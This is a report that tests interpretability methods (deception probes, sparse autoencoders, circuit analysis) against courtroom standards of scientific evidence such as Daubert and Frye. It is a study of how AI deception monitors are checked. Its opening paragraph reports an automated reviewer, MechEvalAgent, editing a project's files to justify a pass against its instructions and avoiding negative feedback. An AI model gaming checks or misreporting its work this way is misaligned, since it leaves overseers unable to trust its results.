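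An automated reviewer needs checking too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so the researchers had to restrict its access. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback.

For deception probes, rerunning the code should catch some important mistakes. A referee who read only Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' paper could hardly have noticed the threshold discrepancy that Cooney and colleagues found in the code. But the code would run the same way if half the "lies" in the data were role-play, so someone who understands deception still has to look at the examples.

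### Reviews that stay open

Lan and colleagues want to collect the criticism that is now scattered across forums, X, private messages and the chat service Discord, where someone may delete it and newcomers may never find it. They propose continuous collaborative reviewing, in which researchers comment on a finding at any time and post replications, failed replications and small corrections that would never become papers. Code and data would appear alongside the discussion. Readers could filter the discussion to see only comments from verified experts, who could remain anonymous to the public.

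The most useful part of the proposal may be a record of which claims depend on which others. If several safety arguments relied on the detection rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported, and someone corrected that rate, the platform would mark those arguments as doubtful and alert anyone following them. Today, people relying on the old figure might never hear about the correction.

The platform would complement formal peer review, but it doesn't exist yet. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users whom they have not yet recruited. They say recruiting may be hard because checking someone else's appendix takes time and brings little prestige, while researchers have deadlines for their own papers. They propose giving reviewers credit for partial contributions and public portfolios like those programmers use when applying for jobs. That might work, but reviewers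 could also favor famous papers and leave an obscure probe in a system card unchecked.

### Open posts and closed models

Many interpretability researchers would say that a forum post with code is easier to check than a journal article. Anyone can run the code the day it appears and criticise the work publicly, whereas a referee's report may take months and stay confidential. Under Daubert, peer review matters because it exposes flaws, so a post whose findings several outsiders have tried to refute may deserve more credit than a refereed paper whose code nobody has run.

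A referee has agreed to read the paper, but nobody has to read a forum post. If a post has no critical comments, it may be correct, or nobody may have checked it. Votes don't help much, since a reader can vote without running anything. The examples of successful criticism are also anecdotes, and we don't know how many errors remain on the forums. A proponent who relies on open review should therefore show who ran the code, on which model, and what happened, including any failed replications.

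Publishing code also isn't enough when the model's weights are secret. Anthropic described its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some detail, but outsiders can't repeat them without the weights. With only the code, they could check that it matched the description but not that it produced the reported results. However careful Anthropic was, the study would fail the item on Bai and colleagues' checklist that requires others to be able to restore the model, data and software.

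The outsider could try the same method on an open model, but success there would not show that the method works on Claude, and Anthropic could attribute a failure to differences between the models.

A developer can allow a good deal of checking without releasing the model's weights. If it publishes every test conversation with its label and probe score, outsiders can dispute the labels and recalculate the error rates at any threshold. If it also releases the recorded activations, they can train rival probes, as well as control probes on shuffled labels. To test the probe on a new kind of lie or try a causal intervention, they need the developer to run their experiments on the model or give them supervised access. Supervised access would come closest to ordinary replication, if the reviewers choose their own tests and the developer can't stop them from publishing a bad result.

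## Are there standards for operating probes and sparse autoencoders?

Two careful teams with full access to the same model can reach different answers if no one has specified which settings to use. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) summarises this Daubert factor as whether standards exist "for controlling the technique's operation". With such standards, an analyst knows what to do before she knows the answer, and others can check whether she did it.

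Forensic DNA typing is a good example of a method with operating standards. American crime laboratories that contribute profiles to the national database have to meet quality standards issued by the FBI. Each laboratory has a written protocol, which includes limits below which a signal doesn't count. Along with the evidence, analysts run a sample with a known profile and a blank with no DNA, and both must give the expected result. Analysts also take regular proficiency tests on samples whose profiles they don't know. Reporting rules cover when they may declare a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. As far as possible, they interpret the crime-scene sample before looking at the suspect's profile, so that the profile can't influence which faint signals they count.

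Some of the standards for DNA typing came from early failures. In People v. Castro (1989), a New York court accepted DNA typing in principle but excluded a claimed match because the laboratory had not followed accepted procedures.

### Choices in building a probe

An analyst who builds a deception probe must choose the training examples, the layer, the token positions to read, how to combine the token scores into one, the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and the threshold. Several of these choices can reverse the conclusion.

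The training examples often matter most. When Natarajan and colleagues varied four of these choices on Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 71.0 percent of the variation in performance, almost the same as on Gemma. The layer accounted for 5.8 percent and the token positions for 0.3 percent. On one dataset, where a model states falsehoods under pressure, Gemma's probe had an AUROC of 0.374 when trained with the standard instructions, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training it with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, which is moderately good.

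The choice of layer can make a large difference, which the Gemma experiment could have missed because it compared only three layers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests whether probes trained on prompts that tell a model to lie also work on its spontaneous deception. Their accuracy was 50 percent at layer 20, no better than guessing, but 87.3 percent at layer 35. Probes trained and tested on responses to the lying instructions were right every time at all five layers, so that easier test could not show which layer to use.

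Pooling can matter even more. In the simple linear probe for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues also tried replacing the plain average with the highest value of a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. The share of missed attacks in very long requests fell from 99.13 to 1.73 percent. But false alarms rose from 0.5 to 13.55 percent on long ordinary requests, and from 8.2 to 75.41 percent on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

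No pooling rule seems best everywhere. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, made fewer weighted errors on Gemini than plain averaging. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a similar probe for unsafe content did consistently worse than plain averaging.

Researchers also differ on regularisation. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) and Natarajan and colleagues both built on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but the first used a penalty of 1,000 and the second a penalty of 1, though the two penalties may be defined differently. Neither result shows how much the difference matters, but a written protocol would have to specify the penalty. The correction to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code showed that changing the threshold can move a detection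 rate from 96 to about 73 percent.

### Choices in training a sparse autoencoder

For an SAE, the analyst chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity, the training data, the training objective and how to label the features. She also needs a random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The choice of seed should be irrelevant, because nobody has a reason to prefer one to another.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in another, and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. On the small model Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with a larger dictionary shared 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained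 on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly well when the feature would be active. The closest counterpart in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So a good label doesn't show that a second analyst would find the same feature.

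This especially weakens claims of absence. If a developer reports that no deception feature was active, the SAE may not have learned one that training with another seed would have produced.

The other settings affect how often features recur:

- *Sparsity.* Many current SAEs use a design called TopK, which keeps only the k most active features for each token. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 percent of features were stable across seeds at k = 64 and 56 percent at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256.
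- *Amount of training data.* Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with one that used 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features was 2 percent with 5 million tokens and 29 percent with 50 million.
- *Dictionary size.* Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.

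In five of the ten models they tested, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features were less likely to recur in a second run than features chosen at random. They measured importance by removing each feature and seeing how much worse the model became at predicting text. On average, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

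This happens because a few activations in these models are enormous. Nearly all the variation lies along one direction, and a TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features. Each run produces its own combination, and the features in it dominate the importance ranking. The large direction also inflates the usual measure of quality. SAEs for one Qwen model reproduced 99.96 percent of the total variation but missed 33 percent of the variation outside that direction.

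Delisle and Tan also found a remedy, which was to remove the direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The two Gemma 2 models hardly had the problem.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided up the same information differently.

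These results are compatible because the features that Delisle and Tan identified as the cause make up only about 1 percent of each dictionary, so a random sample would contain few of them. But someone who picks features from the top of an importance ranking, as researchers often do, will encounter them. A developer could address much of this problem by training several SAEs and reporting how many contain the feature it relies on.

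### One behaviour, thousands of explanations

Mahale's August 2026 study of explanation multiplicity varied many choices at once. It concerns circuit discovery rather than probes or SAEs, but it is the most direct measurement of what happens when analysts have no common protocol. The grid had seven analytic axes, and every option on each axis came from published code:

| Axis | What the analyst chooses | Options | Disagreement left if everyone uses the same option |
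|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | What replaces a component when it is removed | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | What the search tries to preserve | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How good a circuit must be | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the comparison prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | How to word the task | 2 | 72.3% |
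| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

Before the main run, Mahale registered the plan, which covered 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every attempt, leaving 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned the circuits from the other 7,561 into statements of the kind a developer might file with a regulator, such as "early layers, distributed over many components".

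If N combinations produce statements and n of them produce a particular one, the chance that two combinations drawn at random disagree is

1 − Σ n(n−1) / (N(N−1))

where the sum runs over all the different statements. The result was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, with 41.1 percent of the total, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, with 28.5 percent, attributed it to late layers. Fixing the metric helped more than fixing anything else, and it still left 59.4 percent of pairs in disagreement.

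The circuits do not seem to be the same mechanism described in different words. The median pair shared only 4 percent of their connections, and any two circuits agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance. Circuit size explains more of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they were in, 27.1 percent of pairs disagreed. Randomly chosen circuits disagreed 38.2 percent of the time on that test, so the method finds something that random selection does not.

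The study covers one task on one small model, GPT-2 small, and Mahale says nobody has tested whether the result holds at scale. A replication on Pythia 160M was planned but not yet run. Just over half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric. The 73.2 percent figure is based on all combinations being equally likely, but analysts tend to use a few familiar defaults and would probably disagree less often.

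Analysts who used identical settings, including the random seed, would agree almost by definition. Their work would be repeatable, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

### The best of many tries

Freedom to choose settings does more harm when the analyst chooses after seeing results. Suppose a probe at layer 20 misses most of the lies in a test, so she tries layer 25, then 30, and reports layer 35, where it works. She may sincerely believe that layer 20 was a poor choice, just as Laken believed that Semrau had been too tired for the AIMS scan. But she ran the final test only because she disliked the earlier results, and Laken ran the third scan for the same reason.

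To see how much this inflates accuracy, take probes that are worthless and guess on 100 answers, half of them lies. The accuracy of each probe varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. By luck, one such probe in 35 reaches 60 percent. If the probes err independently, the chance that at least one of k probes gets there is 1 − (1 − 0.028)ᵏ:

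| Versions tried | Average accuracy of the best one | Chance that at least one reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 56% | 13% |
| 20 | 59% | 44% |
| 100 | 63% | 94% |

Five layers, five rules for choosing tokens and four penalties already make 100 versions of a probe. In practice the inflation from picking the best one would be smaller, since probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. A bigger test also reduces it. With 1,000 answers, the best of 100 worthless probes averages only about 54 percent.

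Trying many versions is fine if the analyst chooses between them on one set of data and reports the error rate on another. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random seeds, picked the seed that did best on validation data, and reported its errors on separate test data. Choosing the seed this way lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with a typical seed. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better still, but the extra improvement was luck, and reporting that seed's result would have understated the probe's error rate.

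### Benchmarks, checklists and official rules

Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that interpretability had developed without widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. Researchers have produced benchmarks and draft checklists, but these only partly serve as operating standards.

The best-known benchmark for SAEs is SAEBench, which Ghosh and colleagues call the standard one. It lets researchers compare SAEs on equal terms by measuring, among other things, how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions, whether a single feature picks out a given concept, and whether a feature's label predicts when it will be active on new text. But Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens often scored close to the one trained on 500 million, even where hardly any of their features matched. A good score is therefore weak evidence that another run would reproduce the feature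 a developer cites. Delisle and Tan also cite 2026 work by Chanin, which found that several benchmark metrics were noisy or failed to track whether an SAE had recovered features known to be there.

For probes, *Case Study* applies an unofficial, voluntary checklist of 27 criteria on matters such as reliability, baselines and alternative explanations. It rates a claim that rests on an ordinary probe as merely "proposed". A rating of "mechanistically supported" would require control tasks, a causal intervention and agreement between different methods. Lan and colleagues offer draft guidelines, also voluntary, such as running the method on random models or scrambled labels, testing on random samples instead of hand-picked examples, and reporting failures.

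The official rules are more general. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to include an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. These provisions do not specify how to choose a layer or a seed.

Mahale proposes a rule that could fill this gap. The developer lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis with each one, and may file the most common claim only if it accounts for a large enough share of the results. At the loosest tolerance in the study, the required share was 80 percent and the actual share was 41.1 percent. A regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. But the developer could inflate the share by listing only settings that produce the same claim, so someone else should help decide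 what goes on the list.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary 2023 risk management framework. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Neither document provides a protocol for operating a probe or sparse autoencoder. The limited search for this report did not cover recent publications from these standards bodies or the government AI security institutes, any of which may have issued something more specific.

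### Could standards come too early?

Many researchers would object that the methods are too young to standardise. Lan and colleagues favour guidelines, but they accept that a new field benefits from flexibility at first. They worry that guidelines could lock in assumptions too early, or make any study that passes a checklist seem more rigorous than it is.

The recent history of SAEs supports the objection. In early 2025, Paulo and Belrose described TopK as state of the art. A standard written then might well have required TopK and judged SAEs by the share of variation they reproduce. Delisle and Tan have since shown that this objective can make the most important features the least reproducible, and that this measure can hide a large error. Likewise, a standard that required averaging a probe's scores over all tokens would have committed everyone to a method that fails on long requests.

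Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a standard from biology that specifies the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. A similar standard for probes could let the analyst choose the layer, since her skill may matter, but require her to record the choice before the final test. She would also have to log every version she tried, include known lies and known honest answers as controls, and report the error rate on data she had not used before. For an SAE, she would have to train several with different seeds and report how many contained the feature. These rules would apply whichever kind of probe or SAE turns out to be best.

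## Whose acceptance counts as general acceptance?

General acceptance is the oldest of the Daubert factors, and it comes from a case about a lie detector. In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington for shooting a doctor. He had confessed, then withdrawn the confession. A psychologist, William Marston, tested his blood pressure and concluded that the confession was false. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts that Marston had developed the test himself, was eager to promote it, and examined Frye for free, much as Cephos later did for Semrau. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

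The appeal court agreed with the trial judge in a two-page opinion. Van Orsdel (1923) wrote in *Frye v. United States* that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". For the blood pressure test he looked to "physiological and psychological authorities", without explaining why he chose them, how many had to agree, or how he knew what they thought. Marston believed that only psychologists with legal training and experience in lie detection should interpret the results, a group that probably included few people besides him in 1923.

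According to the National Academies, courts applying Frye sometimes found general acceptance on the word of a "self-validating expert". Daubert reduced this risk in federal court by making acceptance one factor among several. Under Daubert, a judge may identify the relevant community and its degree of acceptance, but doesn't have to. Wide acceptance can favour admitting the evidence, and a judge may be sceptical of a known technique that has attracted only "minimal support". In states that kept a version of Frye, including California and New York, evidence from a technique is still inadmissible without general acceptance, so the choice of community can decide whether a jury hears it.

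### Two brain scans in state courts

In early 2009, a parent in San Diego offered a juvenile court a report from No Lie MRI, a company that sold fMRI lie detection, as evidence. The court had to decide whether the parent had sexually abused a child and whether the child should stay out of the home. Stanford Law School's *No Lie MRI being offered as evidence in court* reported that the defence planned to argue that the technique was generally accepted, partly by limiting the relevant community to people who research and develop fMRI lie detection.

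Emily Murphy, who wrote the post, objected that such a small group can't provide effective peer review and has a financial reason to exaggerate accuracy. She would have counted statisticians, cognitive neuroscientists, and researchers who study memory, decision-making and social behaviour. A commenter preferred Michigan's rule, which requires those who speak for a new technique's acceptance to be disinterested. Another reader pointed out that someone who thinks brain-scan lie detection is impossible won't work on it, so the defence's definition would exclude the technique's firmest critics.

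The court never ruled on the definition. Brown (2009) published a letter from the opposing lawyer in *Request to admit No Lie MRI report in California case is withdrawn*. The lawyer had Marcus Raichle, who later testified in Semrau, ready to testify. Raichle was going to say that the relevant scientists did not yet accept the technique as reliable, especially for "real world, high-stakes situations involving individuals". Murphy and her colleagues at Stanford had helped that lawyer, so this is one side's account of a sealed case. But their objection to the definition would hold even if the scan had been accurate.

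Wilson v. Corestaff, in New York, provides little evidence about whether scientists accept fMRI lie detection, although it is often described, accurately, as a decision that the technique failed the Frye test. Cynette Wilson claimed that a temp agency had stopped giving her good assignments because she complained of sexual harassment. Only one witness had heard a manager say so, and Wilson wanted Laken to testify that a scan showed the witness was truthful. Judge Miller (2010), in *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P*, excluded the testimony because credibility is a matter for the jury, and wrote that "no other inquiry is required". Lowenberg, in *Breaking News*, reported after the hearing that the judge therefore did not need to decide whether the technique was reliable.

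In his written opinion, Miller added that "even a cursory review of the scientific literature" showed that the technique lacked acceptance for judging credibility or a person's past mental state. He cited no articles and refused to hold a hearing on the question. Reading the literature is a reasonable way to find out what scientists think, because it includes critics whom the proponent would never call as witnesses. But a cursory reading can't show which scientists object, or how many. In Semrau the choice of community would hardly have mattered, since even Laken's collaborators had written that the technique wasn't ready.

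### Who could be counted for a deception probe?

A hypothetical example illustrates the San Diego reader's point about missing critics. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a view on whether probes can detect deception, and 300 of them think they can. If one in ten of these optimists goes on to build deception probes, but only one in a hundred of the 700 sceptics does, the specialists will be 30 optimists and seven sceptics. Acceptance is then 81 percent among specialists and 30 percent among all 1,000 researchers, though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about the probes.

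Outsiders have the opposite problem, since they may reject a method they have never examined, or accept it because it sounds scientific. Several communities have some claim to be counted. The verdicts below are guesses from the kinds of objection each group tends to raise, not survey results:

| Community | What it can judge well | Likely view of low probe scores as proof of honesty |
|---|---|---|
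| People who build deception probes | How the method works and where it breaks | The most favourable, though many would add conditions |
| Other interpretability researchers | Whether the activations support the claimed meaning | The probe reads something, but perhaps not deception |
| Machine-learning researchers at large | Whether a simpler method does as well | Show that it beats a model that reads the transcript |
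| Statisticians and measurement scientists | Error rates, sample sizes, and whether the score measures what its name implies | Not acceptable without an error rate on unstaged lies |
| Neuroscientists | Inferring a mental state from a pattern of activity | Sceptical, after similar trouble with brain scans |
| Independent evaluators | Whether the result would hold up in a real assessment | Useful with other tests, but not enough alone |

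Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reached roughly the view in the last row. The neuroscientists' warnings about reading deception into a pattern of activity apply to activations too, but their warnings about noisy scanners don't, because software records activations exactly.

A developer that copied the San Diego strategy would count only the first row. Leaving the specialists out in response would be a mistake, because interpretability researchers have found many of the flaws in their own methods. It is better to ask which groups could detect the errors that matter for the proposed use, and then to include people from those groups who have no stake in the answer. If the evidence were used to conclude that a model is not deceptive, those people would include at least some specialists, some statisticians and some outside evaluators.

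### What specialists have written about sparse autoencoders

Opinion on SAEs is better documented than opinion on deception probes. The nearest thing to a joint statement is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and other organisations. It describes SAEs and their close relatives as the most popular methods for breaking a network's activations into parts without using labels, then lists about eight practical and conceptual limitations. For example, when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. SAEs trained on ordinary text also generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat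 conversations had them.

A method can be the most popular in its field without the field accepting that it works well. Sharkey and colleagues report "broad agreement" that how to divide a network into its basic units is still a central problem, but they infer this from the amount of work on it, not from a poll. They also caution that their review doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual author, so a gatekeeper can't assume that all 29 agree with it.

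The dispute over the usefulness of SAEs sharpened in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAE features match a model's concepts, probes trained on those features should perform better when training data are scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 datasets, on questions such as whether a headline made the front page, and trained probes on a few SAE features instead of the raw activations.

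The researchers compared two imaginary practitioners, one who could choose among five ordinary methods and another who could also choose SAE probes. Each picked the method that did best on validation data, and the researchers scored those choices on separate test data. With plenty of training data, the second practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better with wrong training labels and often did worse on text unlike the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

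An unfair comparison could have produced the opposite conclusion. In one test, SAE probes used every token in a passage while ordinary probes used only the last, and the SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of the datasets. When the researchers let the ordinary probes use every token too, that share fell to 8.7 percent. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

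Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety task, recognising harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. SAEs did worse than linear probes. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) announced that the team would give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". The team's conclusion counts for more than an outsider's criticism would, because its members had worked on SAEs for years and one of them was first author of the paper that released a widely used public set of SAEs.

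By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where researchers can measure progress on a concrete task, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a simple method outperforming complex ones.

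These statements are not independent, although together they look like a growing consensus. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is an author of the 29-author review, the study of 113 datasets and the post on priorities, and he gave the talk on the pivot. Other people also contributed to more than one of these. The experiments count as evidence whoever ran them, but the four documents are much weaker evidence of how many researchers have turned against SAEs than documents from four separate groups would be.

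### The case for keeping them

Kantamneni and colleagues did not regard their study as a critique of SAEs in general. Probing is only one use of SAEs, and they allowed that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probing only slightly. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can also point to things nobody had thought to look for. In the same study, one SAE feature led the researchers to notice many wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset, although they later found that an ordinary probe could also have led them to the errors.

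Another defence concerns the experiment in which SAEs trained on random networks got good interpretability scores. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga says the fault probably lies with the automatic labelling, which should improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions. That may be right, and it would be a good reason to continue the research, but it is less help to a developer who wants to rely on today's labels.

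*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to the new approach itself. If researchers must always beat a baseline that doesn't use the model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improved the score, even if it didn't help anyone understand how the model works. This complaint seems fair for basic science, but a gatekeeper deciding whether to believe that a model is honest needs to know how often the method errs and whether a simpler method errs less.

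The disagreement continued into 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known in advance. Two months later Anthropic was using SAE features to help assess Claude Mythos Preview, so at least one leading developer still accepts them for some purposes.

### Accepted for what?

Under Daubert, a method can be valid for one purpose but not another. Knowing the moon's phases can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but knowing that the moon was full won't help it decide whether someone behaved irrationally. Acceptance also depends on purpose. Raichle, a prominent brain-imaging scientist, accepted fMRI in general but objected to using it to decide whether a particular person was lying.

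The polygraph, a descendant of Marston's test, has had this mixed reception for decades. Police use it in interrogations, where a suspect who believes the machine has caught him may confess, and detectives can then check the confession. Courts are much more reluctant to use it. As of 2014, according to *Frye's Backstory*, 29 states excluded polygraph results entirely, 15 admitted them if both sides had agreed beforehand, and only New Mexico admitted them routinely.

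For SAEs and probes, the corresponding distinction is between exploration and certification. Suppose a feature flags 100 transcripts and staff find real cover-ups in 20 of them. That is an excellent result for exploration, because the staff read all 100 and the 80 false leads waste only time. But they still don't know how many cover-ups are in the transcripts that the feature didn't flag. Someone certifying that the model is honest has to know that, and nobody will read those transcripts afterwards to correct a mistake.

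Nanda accepts the first use and doubts the second. In an interview recorded in July 2025 with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda said he thought interpretability had already produced things useful for safety. But he saw no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Many researchers who disagree about SAEs could probably agree with both points.

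A survey that asked researchers whether they "accept" probes or SAEs would therefore be of little use to a gatekeeper, since a yes could mean either thing. A better survey would describe a particular probe, its error rates and the model, and ask whether and how much low scores would change the respondent's mind about the model's honesty. It should report answers separately for the people who build such probes and for everyone else.

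## Is interpretability a scientific method or a skilled judgment?

Some interpretability results, such as a probe's score, come from a fixed calculation. Others depend on an expert's interpretation of the evidence, and the expert might object that questions about testing and error rates don't suit trained judgment. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court of the United States rejected much the same argument about a tyre expert, which a federal appeals court had accepted.

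### The tyre expert

On 6 July 1993 the right rear tyre of the Carmichaels' minivan blew out, and the accident killed one passenger and severely injured others. The survivors sued the tyre's maker and distributor, relying on Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years.

The tread had separated from the body of the tyre. Carlson reasoned that this usually results from either a defect or overdeflection, a kind of misuse in which too little air or too much weight makes the tyre overheat. He said overdeflection leaves four signs: more wear on the tyre's shoulder than along its centre, grooves where the tyre presses against the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks on the rim flange. If he could not find at least two of them by looking and touching, he concluded the tyre was defective.

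The Carmichaels' tyre showed all four signs to a limited degree. It also had two badly repaired punctures, and parts of the tread were bald. Carlson judged none of the signs significant. He dismissed the shoulder wear, for instance, because it was mainly on one side. He could therefore infer a defect from his rule only after using his own judgment to discount the evidence against one.

The trial judge excluded Carlson's opinion. The appeals court reversed because it thought Daubert applied only to experts who rely on scientific principles, not to those who rely on skill or experience. All nine justices disagreed, because Rule 702 also covers technical and other specialised knowledge, and judges could not draw a clear line between that and science. A judge must therefore act as gatekeeper for all expert testimony, but can choose which Daubert factors are reasonable measures of a particular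 expert's reliability. For an engineer who works from experience, the judge might ask how often the method has given wrong results. Some questions may be useful even for experts who rely on a trained sense, such as a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff.

The Court accepted that qualified experts can often identify tyre abuse by sight and touch. It upheld the exclusion of Carlson's testimony because it doubted that he could reliably say what had happened to this tyre. He claimed to understand the significance of tiny differences in wear, yet he couldn't tell whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his first conclusions from photographs, and inspected the tyre only on the morning of his first deposition. Nothing in the record showed that any other expert used his two-sign rule.

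An expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field use in their ordinary work. The Supreme Court noted that nobody had claimed Carlson would have told Michelin in a report that a similar tyre was defective on the same grounds. This standard assumes that the field itself is sound, and the Court pointed out that general acceptance among astrologers doesn't make astrology reliable.

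### Where interpretability depends on skill

An analyst who names an SAE feature has to make choices like Carlson's. Suppose 14 of the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly describe fraud, and the other six describe honest bookkeeping. If she treats the six as insignificant, she will label the feature "fraud", but "accounting" fits all 20. She also has to choose which features to inspect, because a dictionary may contain far too many for her to read them all. If she searches only for labels that mention deception, she will miss a relevant feature that someone has labelled "accounting".

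Reading an attribution graph takes even more judgment. The graph maps how features influence one another and the output as the model processes one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, connections might run from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to the answer "Austin". A full graph is too large to read, so software prunes it to the features and connections that contribute most to the output. The analyst then groups the remaining features, names the groups and decides whether her explanation is complete.

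Pruning can make an incomplete explanation look complete. Suppose one pathway accounts for 60 percent of the influence on an answer, and 40 weak connections account for 1 percent each. If the analyst removes every connection below 2 percent, the graph shows a single clear pathway but omits 40 percent of the influence. If she was looking for deception and the weak connections all relate to hiding something from the user, she has removed the evidence. The researchers who developed these graphs estimated that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes. A reader who sees one persuasive graph can't tell how many unpersuasive ones the analyst set aside.

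Newer tools write their results in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method behind the activation verbalizer that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. The method pairs the verbalizer with a second copy of the model, which tries to reconstruct each activation from the verbalizer's description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

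Anyone can read a verbalizer's description, but deciding how much of it to believe takes judgment. In one case, the verbalizer reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. A reader can check that claim against the text, but a claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore tries to confirm even recurring themes with independent methods before fully trusting them (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A safety report that relied on one striking sentence from a verbalizer would fall short of that ordinary practice, and so of the standard in *Kumho*.

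### How well do labellers agree?

To score a feature label automatically, researchers give a language model the label and some new passages and ask it to predict which passages activate the feature. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators on 30 features. The model's predictions matched the annotators' 97.3 percent of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74. The match rate may be misleadingly high, because two judges can agree very often just by answering "no" if most passages clearly have nothing to do with the label.

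Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

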